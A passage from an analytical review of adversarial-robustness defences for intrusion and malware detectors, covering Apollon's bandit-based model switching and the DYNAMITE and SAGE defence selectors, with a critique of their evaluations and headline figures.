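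The repeat evasion rate is the most useful measure of whether unpredictability helps. Rashid and Such sent an altered program to the detector 100 times and counted how often it got through. A program that evades a fixed detector once will get through all 100 times. The count should be much lower against a pool of models with different weaknesses, because the next model drawn will often catch a program that the last one missed.

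For StratDef under the black-box transfer attack, the average was 95% on DREBIN, 53% on SLEIPNIR and 65.4% on AndroZoo. For the other moving-target defences it was 100%. On DREBIN, an altered program that evaded StratDef once could nearly always do so again, whichever model StratDef used. The attack favours such programs because it discards those that fool only one or two of the substitute models, as a real attacker would. The figures for SLEIPNIR and AndroZoo are more encouraging, and suggest that variety in the pool can make evasion unreliable even when it does not prevent it.

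An attacker can also find out when a defence changes its models. Rashid and Such sent Morphence the same program thousands of times, watched for changes in the answer, and estimated that it replaced its models after roughly 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish an attack before the replacement and face a fixed detector throughout. Rashid and Such recommend that changes to the defence not depend only on what users do, and that designers assume attackers will discover settings such as the number of queries between replacements.

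The query attacks may be less of a threat to network intrusion detectors than to malware scanners. As elShehaby and Matrawy noted, a malware scanner often returns its result to whoever submits a file, but an intrusion detector normally does not return one to whoever sends the traffic. An attacker could still train a substitute model on similar traffic, without seeing the detector's results, and use it to craft attacks that also evade the detector.

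### Apollon: switching for intrusion detection

Paya, Arroni and colleagues (2024), in *Apollon*, applied the idea to network traffic. Unlike StratDef, their system gets its probabilities from feedback. It needs no altered traffic for training and leaves the underlying classifiers unchanged.

Apollon first sorts the training flows into clusters with k-means, which starts from k points, assigns each flow to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its flows, and repeats until the points stop moving. Paya and colleagues used two clusters and five kinds of classifier: a small neural network, naive Bayes (which treats the features as independent), a random forest, a decision tree and logistic regression (a linear model). They trained a separate version of each classifier on each cluster's flows, which gave ten models.

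Apollon assigns a new flow to the nearest cluster, then chooses among that cluster's classifiers. Because k-means always assigns the same flow to the same cluster, the unpredictability has to come from the choice of classifier, although Paya and colleagues describe the clusters as another source of uncertainty for the attacker.

Apollon treats that choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, a name that comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and wants to play the best one, but can identify it only by trying them. In Apollon, each classifier is a machine, and a correct label is a payout.

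The system solves the problem with Thompson sampling. For each classifier, it counts successes S and failures F. These counts define a Beta distribution, Beta(S + 1, F + 1), which describes how plausible each success rate is, given the results so far. With no results, the distribution is Beta(1, 1), and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Its mean is (S + 1)/(S + F + 2), and it narrows as results accumulate. For each flow, the system draws one random number from each classifier's distribution, uses the classifier with the highest number, and updates that classifier's counts.

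Here are three rounds with three classifiers and invented draws:

| Round | Random forest | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Chosen | Label | Its new distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.81 | Logistic regression | Wrong | Beta(1, 2) |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.22 | Random forest | Right | Beta(2, 1) |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.40 | Decision tree | Right | Beta(2, 1) |

After the first round, logistic regression has an average of 1/3, so it will tend to draw lower numbers. After the second, the random forest has an average of 2/3. The decision tree still wins the third round, because it has no results yet and its draw could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The randomness lets the system keep testing classifiers that have few results. It also means that an attacker cannot be sure which classifier the system will use.

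### The cost on ordinary traffic

On unaltered traffic from CIC-IDS-2017, Apollon had an F1 score of 0.770 and a detection rate of 94.2%, against 0.999 and nearly 100% for a random forest on its own. Its F1 was also lower on the other two datasets. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018 it scored 0.730, against 0.996 for the random forest. On CIC-DDoS-2019, which consists mostly of flooding attacks, it scored 0.852, against 0.999 for the decision tree.

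Paya and colleagues' conclusion that Apollon preserves the basic function of an intrusion detector seems generous. If the F1 score on CIC-IDS-2017 describes the malicious class, that score and the 94.2% detection rate together imply that about a third of the alerts were false. But Apollon's detection rate equals its AUC on all three datasets, as it would if both were the average recall of the two classes, so the F1 score might also be an average over both classes. In that case, the share of false alerts was probably even higher.

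The loss is expected, because Apollon spreads flows across several classifiers. On CIC-IDS-2017, it used the random forest and decision tree together for about 40% of flows and the random forest alone for 28%. Most of the other classifiers were worse. Naive Bayes, for example, labelled only 67% of flows correctly.

### Detection under attack

Paya and colleagues then ran three attacks on CIC-IDS-2017: ZOO, HopSkipJump and a generative attack, with 100 iterations or training epochs each. They attacked every single classifier separately, and attacked Apollon as a whole. The detection rates were:

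| Attack | Neural network | Naive Bayes | Random forest | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Apollon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 0.526 | 0.550 | 0.546 | 0.578 | 0.042 | **0.877** |
| HopSkipJump | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.180 | **0.526** |
| Generative | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | **0.425** |

These are large differences. The generative attack evaded every single classifier completely, while Apollon still caught 42.5% of the malicious flows.

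The data for this part of the test probably included about as many benign flows as malicious ones, although Paya and colleagues state that it contained only attack flows. If it had, accuracy would equal the detection rate, but under HopSkipJump the random forest detected nothing and still had an accuracy of 50%.

### Did Apollon adapt, or was it just hard to query?

Paya and colleagues say they preferred a bandit to an ordinary ensemble because it can adapt as attackers change their methods. If adaptation explained the results, Apollon's choices should have changed under attack. They barely did:

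| Traffic | Random forest and decision tree together | Random forest alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 40% | 28% | 68% |
| ZOO | 39% | 28% | 67% |
| HopSkipJump | 36% | 33% | 69% |
| Generative | 48% | 20% | 68% |

Paya and colleagues started Apollon with the same distributions in every experiment and attribute its better detection to the uncertainty in its choices. So the gain probably came from randomness, with little or no contribution from learning during the attack.

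Switching models at random would interfere with all three attacks, because each relies on the detector's outputs. In the linear example from the first section, two queries with packet rates 0.02 apart scored 1.33 and 1.27, which revealed the hidden weight of 3. ZOO relies on the same calculation. If a different model had scored the second query 0.90, the result would have been (1.33 − 0.90)/0.02 = 21.5, and the attacker would have badly misjudged how much that feature mattered.

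But a detector can be harder for an attacker to learn without being any better at recognising altered flows. Paya and colleagues acknowledge that more iterations would probably make the attacks more effective, and say the aim is to increase the effort an attacker needs. An attacker could also send each query several times and average the answers, but they did not test this or measure how much extra effort it would take.

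An attacker could avoid this problem by using a transfer attack. Suppose the attacker trains a random forest and a decision tree on similar traffic, and builds flows that evade both. If those flows also evaded Apollon's versions, Apollon could catch them only when it used another type of model, which it did for about 32% of flows. Its detection rate would then be at most about 32%, lower than any in the attack results. The real rate might be higher, because Apollon trains separate versions for each cluster and some flows would not transfer to them. Transfer is the most important attack missing from the evaluation, because it was so effective against moving-target defences in malware detection.

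The comparison also lacks some simple baselines, because Paya and colleagues compare Apollon only with single models. A system that drew the same classifiers with fixed probabilities would show whether the bandit adds anything. A vote among the five classifiers would show whether switching between them works better than combining them, and Apollon without its clusters would show whether the clusters matter. Paya and colleagues also do not report a repeat evasion rate, so it is unknown how often a flow that evades Apollon once would do so again.

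### Learning makes the choice more predictable

Thompson sampling is designed to stop experimenting once it has found the best option, and stopping removes the unpredictability that seems to have protected Apollon.

Suppose one classifier is right 90% of the time and another 80%. After ten results each, with nine and eight correct, the worse classifier would win the draw about 29% of the time. That would fall to about 2.5% after 100 results each, and practically zero after 1,000. A network can produce 1,000 flows in seconds, so if the labels arrived as quickly, the system would soon behave like a single fixed model.

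Apollon kept varying its choice of classifier in the experiments, and the published algorithm does not fully explain why. In the printed example of its training, each cluster contains more than 270,000 flows. If every flow had counted as a result, the distributions would have become so narrow that Apollon would probably have picked the same classifier for almost every flow in a cluster. Apollon also used a combination of classifiers for about 40% of flows. Paya and colleagues say it does this when the classifiers' draws tie, but draws from continuous distributions almost never tie exactly. The software presumably counts rewards or decides ties differently from the published algorithm. A detector built from the algorithm as written might be much more predictable.

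A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum probability for each classifier. That minimum would lower accuracy on ordinary traffic, because the system would have to keep using classifiers known to be worse.

### Where would the feedback come from?

Apollon needs the correct label for each flow to update its counts. In an experiment, the dataset provides it, and the sample output that Paya and colleagues print shows the actual label beside each prediction. On a real network, nobody has that label when the flow arrives, which is why a detector is needed.

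Analysts could supply some of the labels by investigating alerts, but they would rarely investigate flows that raised no alert, which include every successful evasion. The example below compares two invented detectors on 1,000 flows, 100 of them malicious.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows caught | 80 | 40 |
| False alarms | 45 | 5 |
| Success rate, counting only alerts | 64% | 89% |
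| Success rate, counting every flow without an alert as correct | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| True accuracy | 93.5% | 93.5% |

Detector A catches twice as many attacks, but feedback from alerts would favour detector B, and so would counting a lack of feedback as success. Even with perfect labels, the two would score the same, because a reward for each correct label gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed attack. A selector for intrusion detection would need to penalise missed attacks more heavily, but those are the errors it is least likely to receive feedback on.

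Labels would also arrive late. An analyst may take hours to investigate an alert, and an organisation may discover an intrusion only months afterwards. Until then, the selector keeps using the old counts. Even with immediate feedback, old successes can outweigh new failures, so the selector would be slow to abandon a classifier that a new kind of evasion defeated completely. A classifier with 9,900 successes in 10,000 attempts would need about 1,000 failures in a row before its average success rate fell to 90%. Giving recent results more weight would make the selector respond faster, but also make it easier to manipulate.

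An attacker might manipulate the selector without touching the labels. Suppose a random forest has 99 successes and 1 failure, and logistic regression has 80 successes and 20 failures. Their estimated success rates are 98% and 79.4%. The attacker sends harmless but unusual traffic that the random forest wrongly reports as an attack. Analysts correctly dismiss the alerts, and the selector records each one as a failure. After 25 such failures, the random forest's estimated rate falls to 78.7%, and the selector slightly favours logistic regression. The attacker can then send the real attack in a form that logistic regression misses.

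This attack would be harder against a selector with a long history, and a burst of false alarms might make the analysts suspicious. But the attacker only has to send traffic and needs no access to the system. Rashid and Such's advice that a moving-target defence should not depend solely on user behaviour therefore applies here too, although they were referring to Morphence's limit on queries.

One way to follow that advice is to set the probabilities before deployment, as StratDef does. The attacker then has no live feedback to corrupt, but the system cannot learn from new attacks. Another is for the operator to send test flows with known labels through the detector and update the counts from those alone. The labels would be immediate and correct, and outsiders could not influence them, but the test flows could cover only the kinds of evasion the operator already knew about.

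## How can a system learn which defence suits which flow?

A system can also learn before deployment which defence to choose, using altered flows whose correct labels the designer already has. The designer runs every defence on these flows, records which works best on each flow, and trains a classifier to predict the best defence from a flow's features. Chen and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, built DYNAMITE (April 2025) and its successor SAGE (September 2025) this way. Neither system needs feedback from live traffic, but both depend heavily on how the designer judges which defence is best.

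### Choosing an algorithm for each problem

Computer scientists have studied this kind of choice for decades. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, gave the original description: several algorithms can handle a class of problems, none is best on all of them, and something has to choose. COSEAL's *Algorithm Selection* gives a modern definition. Let m(i, a) measure how well algorithm a performs on problem i. The task is to find a rule s that assigns an algorithm s(i) to each problem so as to maximise the expected value of

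m(i, s(i))

over the problems that the system will meet.

In intrusion detection, each problem is a flow and each algorithm is a defence. If m is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, its expected value is the share of flows that the system labels correctly. Attackers partly control which flows arrive, so a rule that works well on the training flows may do worse once attackers change their methods.

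The definition gives full credit for any defence that labels the flow correctly. DYNAMITE and SAGE instead train the selector to predict one particular defence for each flow, which is a slightly different task.

### From attacked flows to a trained selector

The two systems follow the same basic steps:

1. Prepare the data and split the flows into a training set and a test set.
2. Use the training set to train an undefended neural network, as a baseline, and the defences. DYNAMITE has nine defences, and SAGE adds a tenth, the robust generative adaptation network (RGAN).
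3. Apply every attack to the whole test set at budgets of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. DYNAMITE's six attacks produce 24 altered copies of the test set, and SAGE's nine produce 36.
4. Run every defence on the copies made at ε = 0.1, and label each flow with the defence that did best.
5. Train a second classifier to predict that label from the flow's features. DYNAMITE uses XGBoost, while SAGE tries both XGBoost and a random forest.
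6. At runtime, send each flow to the defence that the second classifier predicts. Only that defence labels the flow as benign or malicious.

The copies made at the other three budgets are for testing. SAGE trains its selector on nine copies and tests it on 27. Chen and colleagues report a split of eight and 16 for DYNAMITE, but six attacks at four budgets would give six and 18.

This split separates the copies by budget but not by flow. Every copy comes from the same test set, so a flow that trains the selector at ε = 0.1 appears again in the evaluation at 0.01, 0.2 and 0.3. The selector may therefore have learned which defence suits that flow. The experiments test whether its choices still work when the attack's strength changes, but they are a weaker test of how it would handle new traffic. A designer could avoid this by setting aside some of the original flows for evaluation before generating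 any altered copies.

The budgets are also hard to interpret for DeepFool, because that attack has no fixed size limit. Chen and colleagues do not explain what the four values of ε change in it. If they change very little, DeepFool's test copies would closely resemble the copy used to train the selector.

Finally, the selector's training data, as Chen and colleagues describe it, contains no unaltered flows. Most flows on a real network would be unaltered, and the selector would still have to assign each one to a defence.

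### What the selector can learn from a flow

The selector receives only the features that the detector receives, so it has to find patterns in them that correlate with the success of each defence.

Some of those patterns may be side effects of how the experiment alters flows. Suppose one column is 1 if a flow uses TCP and 0 otherwise. An attack with a budget of 0.1 could change the 1 to 0.9. No real flow has that value, so a decision tree could detect the altered flow by checking whether the column lies between 0.05 and 0.95. The same rule would work at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, but it would miss a change of 0.01. It would also be useless against real traffic, because nobody can send a flow that is 90% TCP. It is unclear whether the attacks in these experiments could alter such columns, so this is only a possible explanation for some of the selector's success.

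There is better evidence that the selector learns to recognise particular attacks. When Chen and colleagues left an attack out of SAGE's training, performance fell mainly on that attack. They conclude that, for each attack, the selector forms a separate decision region, which is a range of feature values within which it makes the same choice.

### Which defence is best for a flow?

The table below shows how four altered flows could get their labels. The results are invented, and there are only three defences.

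| Flow | Correct label | PGD training | Feature squeezing | Gaussian augmenter | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brute force | Brute force | Benign | Benign | PGD training |
| 2 | Port scan | Benign | Port scan | Benign | Feature squeezing |
| 3 | Flood | Flood | Benign | Flood | Tie |
| 4 | Brute force | Benign | Benign | Benign | None |

The first two flows are easy to label. The third has two equally good defences and the fourth has none, but the selector's training data needs exactly one defence for every flow. Chen and colleagues do not explain in either paper how they label such cases.

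Both cases are probably common. In the SAGE experiments, random choice scored almost as well as the best fixed defence under ZOO on UNSW-NB15, so several defences must have been right about most flows. Under DeepFool on Edge-IIoTset, even an oracle that chose the best defence for each flow had a macro-F1 of only 10.4%, so there were probably many flows that every defence got wrong.

The rule for breaking ties between defences can change what the selector learns. The simplest rule is to choose the first tied defence on the list, as programs often do when several share the highest score. If every defence classifies 80 out of 100 flows correctly, the first defence gets at least 80 of the labels. A selector that always chose it would then appear at least 80% accurate without having learned anything about the flows.

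Another rule is to label each flow with the defence that gives its true class the highest probability. If PGD training gives flow 3 a 60% probability of being a flood and the Gaussian augmenter gives it 90%, the label would be the Gaussian augmenter. This rule also produces a label for flow 4, because one defence gave "brute force" a higher probability than the others, even though all three chose "benign". But confidence is not always comparable between models. For example, training on graded targets may make a distilled model's probabilities less extreme even when it is just as accurate.

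A designer could avoid the problem by training a separate yes-or-no predictor for each defence to estimate the chance that the defence will label a flow correctly. Flow 3 would count as a success for two defences and flow 4 as a failure for all three. At runtime, the system would use the defence with the highest estimate and could raise an alert if every estimate was low. This is closer to the general definition of algorithm selection, because the selector is not penalised for picking either of two good defences.

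The papers also leave some doubt about whether DYNAMITE labels flows one at a time. Chen and colleagues record the results in a performance matrix. In SAGE, each entry is a defence's result on one flow, but in DYNAMITE it is a defence's result on a whole altered copy. In both papers, they say each flow gets the label of the defence that performed best on it, according to measures such as macro-F1. On a single flow, macro-F1 could show little more than whether the flow was classified correctly.

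If DYNAMITE takes its labels from whole copies, every flow in a copy gets the same label. In the table, PGD training classifies two flows correctly and each of the other defences classifies one correctly, so all four flows would get the label "PGD training", including flow 2, which PGD training gets wrong. Ties would almost disappear, but the selector would learn only which attack produced a flow and which defence is best against that attack on average. This reading fits DYNAMITE's oracle, which also chooses once per copy, whereas SAGE's oracle chooses once per flow.

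### A simpler rival: choose by distance

SAGE's evaluation includes a simpler selector, which Chen and colleagues call recommendation-based. It compares a new flow with the training samples and uses the defence that suited similar ones. It measures similarity by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the features.

Suppose a new flow has the features (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), and there are two training samples:

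- The first is (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), and its best defence is PGD training. The distance is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.10.
- The second is (0.50, 0.10, 0.20), and its best defence is feature squeezing. The distance is 0 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40.

The first sample is closer, so the system uses PGD training. Chen and colleagues do not say whether their version uses only the closest sample or combines several. When discussing their results, they also say it uses distance to adjust model parameters, which does not match their description of the method.

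This approach needs no training beyond storing the labelled samples, and a designer can extend it to a new attack by adding examples. But it weights every feature equally. If 40 features are irrelevant to which defence will work and three strongly predict it, differences in the 40 can easily outweigh differences in the three. XGBoost can learn which features matter. Still, the simpler selector's average score was within three points of SAGE's on all four datasets, so most of the benefit of choosing a defence for each flow may not require a sophisticated selector.

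### Why labels are expensive

The designer has to run every defence on a flow to find the best one for it. If the test set held 50,000 flows, SAGE's nine copies at ε = 0.1 would hold 450,000, and running ten defences on each flow would take 4.5 million classifications. Some defences also come in several versions, such as RSLAD10 and RSLAD100, which differ in the strength of their optimisation. The designer also has to run each new defence on all the flows, and generate and label another copy of the test set for each new attack.

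SAGE uses active learning, in which a model helps select its own training examples. Researchers mostly use this method when people have to label data by hand. The model selects the examples predicted to be most useful, people label only those, and the cycle repeats.

Chen and colleagues begin with 10% of the flows, chosen at random within each best-defence class so that every defence is represented. They train a random forest on these flows to predict the best defence. The forest then helps to score the remaining flows, and the system adds a batch of high-scoring ones to the labelled set. After several rounds, they use the labelled flows to train the final selector, which can be XGBoost or another random forest.

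Of the labelled shares tested (1%, 10%, 20% and 50%), the best was 1% on WUSTL-IIoT, 10% on Edge-IIoTset, and 50% on UNSW-NB15 and X-IIoTID. It is unclear how a process that starts with 10% of the flows can produce a labelled set of 1%, unless the final selector receives only part of the labelled data.

As described, the experiment also does not reduce the work of labelling. It starts with a best-defence label for every flow in the pool and needs those labels to draw the first 10% evenly across the defences. Active learning then reduces the data that the final selector trains on, but all ten defences have already run on every flow. To avoid that work, a designer would have to draw the first sample without the labels and run the defences only on the flows that the method selects. Running all ten defences on 1% of the 450,000 flows in the example above would take 45,000 classifications.

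### How SAGE scores a flow

SAGE takes its scoring method from Safaei, VS and colleagues (2023), in *Entropic Open-set Active Learning*, who developed it for images. The score is the difference between two entropies:

S(x) = S_c(x) − S_d(x)

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible outcomes, so it is high when the outcome is uncertain.

The closed-set entropy, S_c, measures uncertainty about the defences that the system knows. For each of the K defences, the random forest gives a probability pᵢ that this defence is the best one. The entropy of that yes-or-no question is

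H(pᵢ) = −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) log₂(1 − pᵢ)

H(pᵢ) is 1 when pᵢ is 0.5 and 0 when pᵢ is 0 or 1. S_c is the average of H(pᵢ) over the K defences.

The distance-based entropy, S_d, depends on where the flow lies in relation to groups of other flows. SAGE uses k-means to sort unlabelled flows into K clusters. If dᵢ is the distance from the flow to the centre of cluster i, the flow's share in that cluster is

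qᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T)

The shares add up to 1, and a nearer cluster gets a larger one. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the shares favour the nearest cluster. Then

S_d = −(1/log K) Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

This is close to 0 when one cluster has nearly all the share, and exactly 1 when every cluster has the same share.

Here are two invented flows, with K = 3 and T = 1. The random forest is equally unsure about both.

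| | Flow A | Flow B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that each defence is best | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
| Entropy for each defence | 1.00, 0.97, 0.47 | 1.00, 0.97, 0.47 |
| **S_c** | **0.81** | **0.81** |
| Distance to each cluster centre | 1, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Share in each cluster | 0.909, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| **S_d** | **0.33** | **1.00** |
| **S** | **0.48** | **−0.19** |

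SAGE prefers the highest scores, so it would label flow A before flow B.

### Keeping a batch diverse

The highest-scoring flows may be nearly identical, particularly since BIM and PGD alter flows in almost the same way. Labelling ten near-identical flows gives the selector little more information than labelling one.

SAGE therefore fills each batch by a farthest-first rule. It starts with the highest-scoring candidate, then repeatedly adds the candidate whose nearest flow in the batch is farthest away, until the batch is full.

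Suppose there is only one feature, and the candidate flows have the values 0.10, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.90. If 0.10 has the highest score, it enters the batch first. The next is 0.90, which is 0.80 away. The third is 0.50, which is 0.40 from both flows already in the batch. A batch of three would leave out 0.12, which is almost the same as 0.10.

After the first pick, the score affects the batch only by determining which flows are on the candidate list. The score has a strong influence if SAGE chooses from just the top few hundred flows. If it chooses from the whole pool, selection depends almost entirely on distance, and the batch will tend to fill with extreme flows. Chen and colleagues do not give the length of the list.

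Safaei and colleagues keep their batches diverse in a different way, by sorting the unlabelled images into clusters and taking the same number from each. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, leaving out the clustering lowered final accuracy by 2.25%. Keeping the clusters but picking images from them at random instead of by score lowered it by 11.33%. The score was therefore much more important than diversity on that task, but the score serves a different purpose in SAGE.

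### Does the score favour unfamiliar attacks?

Chen and colleagues chose this method so that the selector could cope with attacks it had not seen. They say it targets uncertain flows in sparsely represented regions, which are marked by a high S_d. But the score subtracts S_d, and SAGE picks the flows with the highest scores. Between two equally uncertain flows, it will therefore pick the one with the lower S_d, which by their account is the more familiar one. Flow B, with an S_d of 1, could never score above 0, however uncertain the random forest was about it.

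The stated purpose of the subtraction is to avoid outliers that are hard to classify but add little to the selector's training. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the aim of seeking out sparse regions.

The formula makes more sense in its original setting, where Safaei and colleagues wanted to train a classifier on certain categories of image from a pool that also contained irrelevant ones. Labelling an irrelevant image wastes an annotator's time, so the method is designed to avoid selecting them. It forms its clusters from images that annotators have already marked as irrelevant, so a low S_d means that an image resembles one group of irrelevant images. A relevant image should have a low S_c, because the classifier recognises it, and a high S_d, because it belongs to none of those groups. The method therefore selects the images with the *lowest* S for labelling.

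SAGE reverses this and takes the highest score. Its clusters come from unlabelled flows in the training pool, which holds only attacks that the designer already has, all at a budget of 0.1. A low S_d therefore shows only that a flow is closer to one ordinary group than to the others. The reversal would be reasonable if the clusters consisted of unfamiliar attacks, because a high score would then mean that a flow was uncertain and close to a group of such attacks.

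S_d is also a poor measure of unfamiliarity, because it depends on the differences between the distances and not on their size. A flow at distances of 10, 13 and 13 from the three centres has the same shares as flow A, at 1, 4 and 4, so it also gets an S_d of 0.33, even though it is much farther from every centre. A flow at a distance of 1 from all three centres gets an S_d of 1, even though it is close to all of them.

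To make the two entropies informative, Safaei and colleagues trained a neural network to be unsure about images that annotators had marked as irrelevant and to pull each cluster of those images together, because they found that ordinary training did not guarantee either result. SAGE applies the formula to a random forest, which has no equivalent training. A random forest also does not normally produce the learned features that the distances are supposed to depend on, and Chen and colleagues do not say what they use instead.

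S_d may even have played little part in the results. In one passage, Chen and colleagues say that they rank flows by the random forest's entropy, which would be S_c alone. They compared their method with three other kinds of active learning, and it was usually the best or tied for the best. But they did not report a comparison of the method with and without S_d. That comparison would show whether the term helps, and it would be easy to run because the labels already exist.

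Whichever sign is right, active learning can only choose among the flows in the pool. If the pool contains no flows from a new attack, the selector has to rely on that attack's resemblance to the old ones.

### Predicting the attack instead

SAGE appears to be the only direct extension of DYNAMITE so far, and nobody outside the group seems to have published a replication. Researchers have tried a similar idea for image classifiers. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a "sentinel" network that predicts the type of attack behind each image. The network uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to learn a numerical description of each attack type. At runtime it finds the description closest to the image and uses it to choose a router, which combines the outputs of several expert networks.

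Labels for this kind of selector are easy to produce, because whoever generates an altered image or flow knows which attack produced it. Labelling doesn't require running every defence or breaking ties between them. But the type of attack may not determine the best defence. If flows 1 and 2 in the earlier table both came from FGSM, a selector that chose one defence for all FGSM flows would get at least one of them wrong.

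## How large are the measured gains from choosing a defence for each flow?

On average, the selectors in DYNAMITE and SAGE beat the best static defence (one defence used for every flow) by 2 to 9 points of macro-F1. The papers' abstracts give much larger improvements, 65.8% and 201%, because of how Chen and colleagues averaged their results.

### The average scores

The table gives macro-F1 in per cent, averaged over the attacks in each study. The test used budgets that the selectors had not trained on.

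| | Selector | Best static defence | Distance-based selector | Random choice | No defence | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNAMITE, UNSW-NB15 | **77.5** | 69.6 | not tested | 61.6 | 38.1 | 79.2 |
| DYNAMITE, WUSTL-IIoT | **66.7** | 58.5 | not tested | 49.9 | 32.3 | 75.2 |
| SAGE, UNSW-NB15 | **85.0** | 76.2 | 82.1 | 64.2 | 35.8 | 93.4 |
| SAGE, WUSTL-IIoT | **61.4** | 59.5 | 60.7 | 43.3 | 30.2 | 83.3 |
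| SAGE, X-IIoTID | **84.9** | 80.3 | 83.9 | 59.8 | 18.0 | 95.9 |
| SAGE, Edge-IIoTset | **82.6** | 79.7 | 82.1 | 69.2 | 70.6 | 86.5 |

The static baseline is fair because Chen and colleagues picked the defence with the highest average on the training attacks, as a careful operator with the same data would have done.

Both selectors beat random choice on every dataset, by 13 to 25 points. Always using the best static defence gives at least half of that gain, and matching defences to flows adds the rest. On Edge-IIoTset, random choice did slightly worse than no defence, so choosing badly from a portfolio can do harm.

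SAGE beats the distance-based selector, which copies the choice that suited similar flows, by 3.0 points on UNSW-NB15 and by less than one point on the other three datasets. On WUSTL-IIoT and X-IIoTID, the simpler selector was ahead under five of the nine attacks. Chen and colleagues repeated the random baseline 100 times, but they report no repeat runs or margins of error for SAGE, so leads of under a point could be due to chance.

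All of these scores are for attacks that the selector met in training, from an attacker who ignores the selector.

### Ordinary traffic

The SAGE study also tested unaltered flows, which make up most of the traffic on a real network. (There are no such scores for DYNAMITE.)

| Macro-F1 on clean data (%) | UNSW-NB15 | WUSTL-IIoT | X-IIoTID | Edge-IIoTset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.7 | 94.2 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
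| Best static defence | 88.7 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Random choice | 89.4 | 89.1 | 97.0 | 91.2 |
| Distance-based selector | 96.8 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| SAGE | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 97.8 |
| Oracle | 99.1 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

SAGE beat the best static defence by 3 to 6 points. It also beat the undefended network on every dataset except X-IIoTID, where it was 0.2 points behind. Defences often reduce accuracy on ordinary traffic, as the Gaussian augmenter did on X-IIoTID. The selector seems to have avoided this loss, even though its training data, as described, contained no unaltered flows.

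Macro-F1 does not show how many false alarms there were, though. An operator would want the false-positive rate, which Chen and colleagues do not report for either system.

### Where the 201% comes from

SAGE's headline result is "an average F1-score improvement of 201%" over the best existing defences. The figure comes from WUSTL-IIoT alone, not from an average over the four datasets. SAGE's lead over the best static defence, TRADES, was smaller on WUSTL-IIoT than on the other three.

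| Attack | TRADES | SAGE | Difference (points) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 2.1 | 40.5 | +38.3 | +1,800.0% |
| CaFA | 20.9 | 32.2 | +11.4 | +54.6% |
| ZOO | 94.8 | 97.5 | +2.7 | +2.8% |
| AutoPGD | 65.3 | 66.0 | +0.7 | +1.1% |
| FGSM | 68.7 | 62.6 | −6.1 | −8.9% |
| SINI-FGSM | 67.6 | 61.5 | −6.1 | −9.1% |
| BIM | 67.2 | 60.9 | −6.3 | −9.4% |
| PGD | 67.2 | 60.9 | −6.3 | −9.4% |
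| VNI-FGSM | 81.7 | 70.9 | −10.8 | −13.2% |
| **Average** | **59.5** | **61.4** | **+1.9** | **+201%** |

Chen and colleagues divided SAGE's score by the static score for each attack and then averaged the nine relative changes:

(1,800.0 + 54.6 + 2.8 + 1.1 − 8.9 − 9.1 − 9.4 − 9.4 − 13.2) / 9 ≈ 201

DeepFool contributes 1,800/9 = 200 of the 201 percentage points. Without it, the average relative change is about 1%. Averaging the scores before comparing them gives SAGE an improvement of about 3% (61.4 against 59.5).

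The average of ratios also depends on which system is the baseline. SAGE is on average 201% better than TRADES, but TRADES is on average only 9% worse than SAGE, because a score can rise by any multiple but cannot fall by more than 100%. *How not to lie with statistics* warns that arithmetic means of normalised benchmark results lead to mistaken conclusions, and recommends the geometric mean, which gives consistent results whichever system is the baseline. The geometric mean of the nine ratios here is an improvement of about 38% for SAGE. That gain still depends on DeepFool, without which SAGE would be about 1% worse than TRADES.

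The same calculation gives 15.2% on UNSW-NB15, 5.7% on X-IIoTID and 36.5% on Edge-IIoTset. The Edge-IIoTset figure is large mainly because SAGE raised macro-F1 under DeepFool from 1.5% to 5.9%, a relative gain of 293% that still leaves the detector failing.

DYNAMITE's 65.8% arises in the same way, also on WUSTL-IIoT. Chen and colleagues averaged the relative changes under DeepFool, FGSM, ZOO, PGD, BIM and AutoPGD:

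(352.2 + 20.4 + 9.1 + 7.9 + 7.9 − 2.9) / 6 ≈ 65.8

The large gain is again under DeepFool, where the score rose from 5.6% to 25.4%. The average score rose from 58.5% to 66.7%, a good improvement of 8.2 points, or 14%.

### How much of the gain depends on DeepFool?

| Selector's lead over the best static defence (points) | All attacks | Without DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| DYNAMITE, UNSW-NB15 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
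| DYNAMITE, WUSTL-IIoT | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| SAGE, UNSW-NB15 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| SAGE, WUSTL-IIoT | 1.9 | −2.6 |
| SAGE, X-IIoTID | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| SAGE, Edge-IIoTset | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Five of the six leads remain when DeepFool is excluded, so the case for selection does not depend on one attack. SAGE beat the static defence under all nine attacks on UNSW-NB15 and X-IIoTID, and under seven of nine on Edge-IIoTset. DYNAMITE won ten of its twelve comparisons.

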